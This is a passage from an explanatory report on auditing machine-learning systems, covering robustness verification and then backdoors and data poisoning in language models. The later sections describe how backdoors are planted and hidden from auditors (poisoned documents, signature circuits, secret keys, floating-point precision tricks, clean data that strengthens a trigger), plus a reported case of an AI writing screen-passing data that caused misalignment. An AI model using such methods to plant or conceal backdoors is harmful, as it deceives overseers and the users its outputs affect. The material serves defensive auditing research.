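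Robustness also differs from correctness. A network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust, even when that label is wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a network that classifies particle-physics events. Of 500,000 test events, 82.88% had a certificate, but only 62.69% had both a certificate and the right label. For about a fifth of the events, small changes to the input provably could not change the network's wrong answer. Auditors should therefore ask for certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified.

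### Interval bounds on a small network

Most verifiers handle networks built from ReLU units. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs and two such units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.2

At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. The claim is that the score stays positive when each input value changes by up to ε.

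The simplest method works out the range of each quantity in turn. If ε is 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Their difference is at least 0, so h₁ is at least 0. Their sum is at least 0.8, so h₂ is at least 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. These few steps of arithmetic prove the claim for all the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

| ε | Lowest h₁ | Lowest h₂ | Interval bound on the score | True minimum |
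|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

When ε is 0.2, the interval bound is negative, although the true minimum is 0.1. The method takes the lowest value of each unit separately, but no single input produces both of these values. h₂ is 0.1 only at the input (0.4, 0.2), where h₁ is 0.2 instead of 0.

When ε is 0.3, the claim is false because the input (0.3, 0.2) gives h₁ = 0.1, h₂ = 0 and a score of −0.1. Interval bounds are negative in both cases, so the auditor can't use them to determine which of the two claims is true.

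### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which preserves the connection between the units and the inputs. Since ReLU(z) is never less than z, h₁ is at least x₁ − x₂. When ε is 0.2, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is always positive, so it equals h₂ exactly. Adding these gives

score ≥ (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.2 = 2x₁ − 0.7

Here x₂ cancels out. Since x₁ is at least 0.4, the score is at least 0.1. This proves the claim, which interval bounds could not prove.

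Straight-line bounds are not always tight enough to prove a property. Suppose the score must also never exceed 0.95. The input of h₁ ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, and the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU over this range is 0.75(z + 0.2). With this line, the verifier can prove only that the score is at most 1.0.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem where the ReLU bends. If x₁ is at least x₂, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₁ − 0.7, which is at most 0.9. If x₁ is less than x₂, h₁ is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is at most 0.7. Both bounds are below 0.95, which proves the limit.

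Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 units that might be on either side of their bend could produce about a billion cases. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these by adjusting the slopes of the lines, choosing carefully which unit to split next, and dropping a case as soon as its bound is good enough to prove robustness there.

### Exact solvers

Another approach is to hand the entire problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer solver can represent h₁ exactly with an extra variable d that must be 0 or 1. When ε is 0.2 and z is x₁ − x₂, the constraints are

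h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z, h₁ ≤ 0.6d, h₁ ≤ z + 0.2(1 − d)

The constraints force h₁ to equal z if d is 1 and 0 if d is 0. The solver then finds the lowest possible score. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead treat the problem as logic, and search for an input that satisfies the network's equations and the condition "score ≤ 0".

Robustness verification is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every network. However, better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*).

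### Soundness and completeness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, as the example with ε = 0.2 showed. An attack program that reported "robust" whenever it found no counterexample would be complete but unsound. Exact solvers and branch-and-bound methods are sound and complete in theory, but they may run out of time and return "unknown".

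An auditor can use an incomplete verifier, because "unknown" means only that the verifier has neither proved robustness nor found a counterexample. An unsound verifier is more dangerous, because it may certify a network as robust when a counterexample exists.

One of the least compute-intensive sound methods uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. In the example, moving each input by ε changes the input of each unit by at most 2ε, so the score changes by at most 4ε. Since the score starts at 0.5, it stays positive if ε is below 0.125. The true limit is 0.25, so the method proves robustness for only half of the true range. But the same constant applies to every input, and each check takes milliseconds. Murray notes that recent work applies such checks to models with billions of parameters.

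### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build a new classifier g from any classifier f without analysing the network. To classify an image, g adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label.

A small change to the image barely affects the cloud of noisy copies around it, so it can't change many of the votes. Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label. In the worst case for g, the boundary between labels is a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of Euclidean size δ then lowers the probability to

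Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The label keeps its majority as long as this probability is above one half, which is true for every δ smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For example, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, if σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence bound, similar to the bounds auditors use for failure rates. Their proof is therefore probabilistic, and they accept a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is too large.

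The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), where α is the accepted error probability. For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.81σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25. Using a million copies would take ten times the computation and raise the maximum radius only to 1.09.

More noise raises the ceiling faster but makes images harder to recognise. The table gives the results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

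| Euclidean radius | Accuracy without an attacker | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The certificate applies only to g, so it guarantees nothing about the live system if the company deploys f to save computing time. An auditor should also ask how many copies the live system uses. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, while classifying it with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. But with 100 copies, the vote was often too close to decide, and the system gave no answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. An attacker can stop the system from answering by pushing the vote close to a tie, using a change within the certified radius.

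### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem has a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two.

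The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. The table shows some of the winner's results.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
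| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of mostly +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A problem counts as solved whether the tool proves robustness or finds a counterexample, so a solve rate of 94% does not mean that 94% of the networks are robust. The rate also poorly predicts how a tool will do on a company's own network, because the researchers who propose the problems choose ones that are neither trivial nor hopeless. Several groups also removed cases that a simple method could already prove.

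The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 problems include changes to a single pixel, which keep most of the network's units on one side of their bend. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and their creators had simplified them. Each colour value could move by only 1 out of 255, yet the winner left 77 of 200 problems unsolved. Transformers, the design behind current language models, multiply computed values by one another, and straight lines approximate these products badly.

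Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Ladner and colleagues list a network with 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. The top network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 93.68% clean accuracy and classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack, but the second figure is unproven and a future attack might lower it. I expect the RobustBench network to be the better product for most uses, but only the certified network supports a claim about attacks that nobody has tried.

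Most deployed systems are far larger than the networks in the competition. Apart from VGG-16, a 2014 design, most of those networks have at most a few million parameters, while commercial language models have billions or more. The competition networks also output a fixed-length list of numbers, whereas a chatbot writes text of any length.

### Certificates for language models

The sentence classifiers in the table are close in design to the ranking tool. Their developers took sentences from two safety tasks, one of which is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. They generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to convert them into vectors of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all these vectors. The verifier then had to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

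A proof of this kind covers the 4,000 parameters of the small network but not the language model that produces the vectors. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. A counterexample is also harder to interpret than usual, because it is a point in the box that no sentence may produce.

For the ranking tool, a verifier could prove that no change to the vector within a stated distance moves the scoring network's output by more than 5 points. To extend this to invisible text, someone would have to prove how far 200 hidden words can move the vector. That distance depends on the language model, which is much too large for these verifiers.

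Some researchers have applied certification directly to language models. *CluCERT* (2025) uses a form of randomised smoothing to certify results when an attacker replaces words with synonyms, because many older methods don't work on models that are so large, expensive to run and restricted in access. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies unmodified models on certain tasks under changes that no attacker chose, but only to a limited extent and with conservative guarantees.

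*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a further problem with certifying free text. In a classifier's certificate, any change of output counts as a failure, but a chatbot can word a harmless answer in many ways. Each word also affects the probabilities of all later words. The paper therefore certifies only that an attacker who tampers with a limited amount of training data cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output. None of these results proves that a deployed chatbot will resist prompt injection.

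### Whether small distances matter

Critics object that certificates, like the attack tests on images, cover changes that matter little in practice. The certified distances can be even smaller than those in the attack tests. Changing every colour value of an ImageNet image by 8 on a scale of 255 is a Euclidean distance of about 12, but the smoothed classifier with 49% certified accuracy is guaranteed only up to a distance of 0.5. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) acknowledges that most work until then had concerned small distances between images.

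Verification researchers can reply that the method works for any perturbation set they can describe mathematically. One group in VNN-COMP put a second network in front of a digit classifier to slant the digit by a variable amount, so the verifier can cover a range of slants instead of a range of pixel values. The winner solved all 72 of these problems and proved robustness in 64 of them. The certificates cover only the slanted images that the second network can generate, so their relevance to real inputs depends on how realistic those images are.

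Another group modelled the movement of a robot's camera, and the winner proved 93 of 100 cases. But the camera moved by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a real robot's camera would. The objection is therefore still strong for images. It is weaker for networks whose inputs are a few physical measurements, because the perturbation set can cover a large part of the conditions the system will operate in. For example, one set of problems in the competition requires a controller's safety property to hold in every state within stated bounds.

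### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, calculated left to right, gives 0 because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 1. A proof about the exact network may therefore be false for the program that runs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used such errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's robustness claims.

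Szász and colleagues used this problem to build a backdoor. They added units that compute a sum like the one above and change the network's labels if the result matches a particular precision or order of addition. One of their networks classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same weights. They tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, and all ten missed this backdoor.

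Untampered networks seem much safer. Murray searched for false certificates on three ordinarily trained image classifiers and found none among the test images at the usual distances. The false certificates Murray did find were for distances of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the networks by adding a huge constant to the units of one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, adding a large number to a small one rounds away the small one's last digits. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9%.

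A verifier can allow for rounding by requiring a larger safety margin. Murray's certifier does this, and it rejected all the false certificates. Certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.17% on the unaltered digit classifier. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though extra measurements before deployment raised it to 27.52%. The method covers only simple layered networks and standard rounding rules. Szász and colleagues expect that any verifier that is sound in practice will need strong assumptions about the hardware and the order of operations. An auditor should therefore record the deployed system's precision, hardware and software library, and be more suspicious of certificates if the weights came from an unknown source.

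### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94. Agate gave 955, mostly because of a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

These counts probably miss some false proofs. The organisers can rerun a counterexample, but they usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, a tool called SobolBox samples the network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the samples stay well within the limits, a method its developer describes as unsound. It still got full marks on two groups of problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared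 with 123 for the winner. The creators of those problems had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof there.

Some benchmarks address this by hiding counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, or by building networks from logic puzzles with known answers. A more general remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. In the two-unit example, the proof that the score never exceeds 0.95 consists of two cases with one inequality each. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, regardless of how the verifier chose the split.

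*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible, which makes a small proof checker attractive. However, the proofs can be enormous. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) made proofs 37% to 82% smaller by removing unnecessary steps, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

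Few verifiers produce proofs so far. Marabou does, but its built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. *PICID* (2025) identifies only one formally verified checker, and it works only for small networks. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof covers only the network and property that someone entered, so it can't reveal that the perturbation set was too small or that the live system rounds differently.

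### Small, fixed systems and ISO/IEC 24029-2

Many of these difficulties don't arise in aviation. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Early verifiers took seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. They found counterexamples for 47, which engineers could examine before using any such network in flight.

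The manufacturer Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The properties to be checked resemble ordinary engineering requirements. Some limit how far the estimate may move when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%, and others require it to stay within an expected range under given conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17.

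Such systems suit formal proof because they are small, their inputs have physical meaning, and engineers can fix the weights and the hardware before approval. A certificate then stays valid until somebody changes the weights or the hardware. Even if verifiers could handle a chatbot's size, a provider that updates it every few weeks would need a new proof each time.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the part of the ISO/IEC robustness series on formal proof, sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, that adopts the same text unchanged. An auditor who follows the standard still has to decide whether the chosen property and perturbation set fit the system's use.

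In a hypothetical audit of the ranking tool's scoring network, the auditor runs a verifier on the vectors of 1,000 past applications and reports 940 proofs, no counterexamples and 60 unknowns. The report should identify the exact weights, the distance, the arithmetic and the verifier version. The 60 unknowns do not count as passes, so the auditor could give them more computing time, search for counterexamples with attacks, or try to certify a smaller distance.

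## Hidden backdoors and poisoned training data

A formal proof covers every input in a specified perturbation set. Auditors cannot specify such a set to prove that the ranking tool's language model contains no backdoor, because only the person who planted a backdoor would know its trigger.

### What "no backdoor" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define a backdoor for classifiers with two labels, 1 and −1. A malicious trainer delivers a classifier h and keeps a secret key k. With the key, a procedure called Activate turns any input x into a very similar input that gets the opposite label:

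h(Activate(x, k)) = −h(x)

To confirm that h has no backdoor, an auditor would have to show that no such key and procedure exist. As with invisible text, there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. A trigger can be a phrase, but *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also mentions sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words. The auditor also may not know what the trigger does.

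A triggered input resembles an adversarial example in that a small change causes a wrong answer. But adversarial examples arise without anyone planting them, and anybody may find them, whereas a backdoor is meant for the person with the key. A backdoor can also work with much smaller changes. For an input of d numbers, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues put the size of a naturally occurring adversarial change at roughly √d, and the size of the change their backdoor needs at about d^ε, for some small ε. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, these sizes are about 100 and 2.5.

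Backdoors are hard to tell apart from ordinary faults because the difference is that someone planted them on purpose, and a model's weights don't record intent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence agency IARPA. It reports that models nobody had tampered with often contain "natural trojans", shortcuts that an attacker can exploit just like a planted trigger. For example, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grass. Such shortcuts caused false alarms throughout the programme.

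If an auditor finds that the word "Heidelberg" adds 30 points to any CV's score, the company has to fix the tool whatever the cause. To call it a backdoor, the auditor also needs evidence of how the model came to behave this way.

### How little poison an attacker needs

Data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into somebody else's training data, can create a backdoor without the attacker training the model. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

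Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest were trained on 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

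The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the hiring company does. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and barely differed between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated backdoors might need more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive developers' pre-release safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

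Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

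Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In simplified form, let a be how strongly the copy associates German with the number task, and b how strongly it associates German with the name Michael. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so these lists establish only that

a + b = 1

Training then tends to attribute the effect to the task, which leaves b near 0, and Michael's assistant answers in English when asked about anything other than number lists. The clean lists, which contain the same task without the German influence, push a towards 0, so b has to rise towards 1.

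The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". The classifier read only 9.8% of other patched digits as 7, but this rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without patches to the training data.

An auditor who fine-tunes a model on one suspicious file and sees no effect cannot conclude that the file is harmless. The test has to use the full mixture of training data.

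Reading the training data also has limits, since data such as lists of numbers may show no sign of the behavior they teach. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes research on a model trained only on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. The model adopted the bad Terminator's goals when told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) reports that Claude, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small model misaligned.

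### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. As is usual in cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. They give two kinds of construction, which rest on different assumptions.

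One type of backdoor uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. The attacker adds a small circuit that reads part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. On a loan application, the signature might sit in the last digits of the requested amount. The circuit overrides the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid. The public key inside the circuit can check signatures but not create them, so an auditor who can only send queries has no feasible way to find even one input that triggers the override.

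This proof needs two premises:

1. One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on this.
2. The auditor has black-box access only.

An auditor with white-box access can look for the circuit by inspecting the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) describes the circuit as easy to discover this way.

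The other construction hides the backdoor from auditors who have the weights. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer instead draws them from a distribution with a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to x then shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the sum.

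The proof that nobody can detect this needs four premises:

1. The trainer uses random Fourier features.
2. The trainer controls the random numbers.
3. The auditor can run only efficient algorithms.
4. Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

If these assumptions hold, the weights, the training data and even the random numbers don't help the auditor find the backdoor, because they look like those of an honestly trained model. However, the same key works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use the backdoor too.

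Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, based on a different hardness assumption.

### What the proofs leave open

None of this proves that an auditor cannot find a backdoor in an ordinary language model. The signature circuit fits into any network, but the proof that it is undetectable does not cover an auditor who has the weights. The backdoors that stay hidden even from that auditor need a network with one hidden layer and an untrained first set of weights. Language models have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could stay hidden in such networks.

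If their assumptions hold, the proofs rule out a scanner that works for every training method. They also limit formal verification. A sound verifier would never certify one of these backdoored classifiers as robust to changes as large as the key. If it certified the honest classifiers, its results would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the proof rules out for any efficient verifier. So no efficient, sound verifier can certify the honest classifiers, even if they are perfectly robust.

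Later backdoor constructions cover more kinds of model, but each has its own restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) allows any training method, but the trainer must then obfuscate the network by rewriting it so that nobody can work out how it computes its answers. An auditor could guard against this backdoor by refusing to approve obfuscated models.

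*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks. The first layer must still be random and untrained, and the later layers may not stretch or shrink distances too much. For such networks, the honest and backdoored weights have such similar distributions that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The key lets its owner find pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, which nobody else can feasibly do.

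Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that people without the key to the random Fourier features backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor may therefore give its owner no special power, even though it is hidden.

Eggen and colleagues studied the models closest to those in actual use. They planted backdoors in two common image classifiers, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, by strengthening a direction each network had already learned. Five known defences failed to remove the backdoor without ruining the classifier. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their backdoor is undetectable.

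All of these attackers control the training or the weights. Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only poison the labels of training examples cannot achieve the same secrecy. The model learns the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, training cannot install it.

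This is reassuring mainly after an attack, when investigators have collected inputs that set off the backdoor. An auditor examining the ranking tool before an attack has no such inputs.

### What detectors find in practice

Most detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the weights but no knowledge of the backdoor. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning examples, so a model given only the special markers that normally frame a chat often outputs fragments of those examples, sometimes with the trigger in them. The scanner collects phrases that recur in these outputs and tests each one. A phrase is suspicious if the model's attention concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt and the output becomes almost fully predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the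 backdoor, which makes the search easier.

Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula.

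The scanner is less suited to triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step, generating text without a prompt, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

In TrojAI, trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. Reese and colleagues measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. In one round with language models, four teams' best detectors scored 1, but every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results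 varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This should worry an auditor, because an attacker who can submit many job applications doesn't need a trigger that works every time. The programme covered no models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Finding an input that causes bad behaviour is much easier than finding the planted trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, participants received poisoned models and a list of the malicious outputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an entry that could force those outputs with a 98.7% success rate. Its score for recovering the real triggers was only 0.167, compared with 0.14 for random sentences, because it had mostly found adversarial examples instead.

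Some methods examine a model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used one to recover part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, but an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) instead used only queries, feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. It found triggers in about 2% of iterations overall, but in one experiment it found none in 200.

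Activation analysis examines the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Reese and colleagues averaged these numbers over triggered inputs and over clean ones, then checked which average a new input's numbers were closer to. The mean AUC across the backdoors they tested was 0.935. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports almost perfect separation with a more detailed analysis. In both cases, the researchers already knew the trigger, which an auditor does not know.

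Activation analysis may be more useful for flagging suspicious inputs once a system is running. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUC values above 0.94 for several methods on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. Activation-based methods did worse when the trigger depended on context.

The trading firm Jane Street ran a contest that resembles an auditor's task more closely. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Participants got the full weights and access to the activations, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Three people fully solved one model and nobody fully solved the other two, according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The trigger people found was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical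 simulation on a grid. Participants knew that each model had a backdoor, whereas an auditor has to consider that a model may have none.

### Removal without detection

If nobody can reliably find backdoors, it may be better to treat every model as though it had one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

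Their method builds on an old way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some pairs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The u cancels out, and the program never receives x and y as a pair. Repeating this with other values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

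Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues similarly query a suspect model on random inputs related to the one of interest and combine the answers, so an attacker's trigger never reaches the model intact. They prove that this removes even undetectable backdoors, and it needs only black-box access. But they must assume that the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and nobody has shown that this holds for the right scores for job applicants.

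Randomised smoothing, which also averages over altered inputs, is weaker here because those inputs stay close to the original, and a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers to all of them.

Practical removal methods have no such proofs. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) plants extra triggers that the defender knows, which draws the unknown backdoor's internal representation towards theirs. It then fine-tunes the model to respond normally. This cut the average attack success rate to 4.41%, so an attacker who can keep trying could still succeed.

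The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) compared methods for removing backdoors under conditions like those of the hiring company. According to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, teams received poisoned language models but no training data, description of the backdoor or clean model for comparison. Scores combined how well teams removed the backdoor with how useful the model was on normal tasks. The winning team scored 90.98 out of 100 overall, but 76.21 on its weakest task. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that a model is clean.

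### Evidence about how a model was made

Since tests of the finished model can't confirm that it has no backdoor, an auditor can try to verify narrower claims about its training.

Data provenance records show where each training example came from, who could change it, and which examples the final training run used. The hiring company can provide these records for the fine-tuning data. The auditor might pick 200 past applications at random and trace each to an upload and a recruiter's decision. A fingerprint of the whole dataset, stored before training, would reveal later changes. Together, these checks can give good evidence that no employee secretly added records.

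But a genuine source can supply poisoned content. Applicants write their own CVs, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. The company may not even have a list of the training data sources for the language model it downloaded.

A certified defence limits the effect of a stated number of poisoned records, wherever they came from. Suppose the company uses a fixed rule to sort 50,000 past applications into 101 groups by their content, trains a separate scoring network on each group, and publishes the median of the 101 scores. Each added record goes into only one group, so ten poisoned records can affect at most ten networks.

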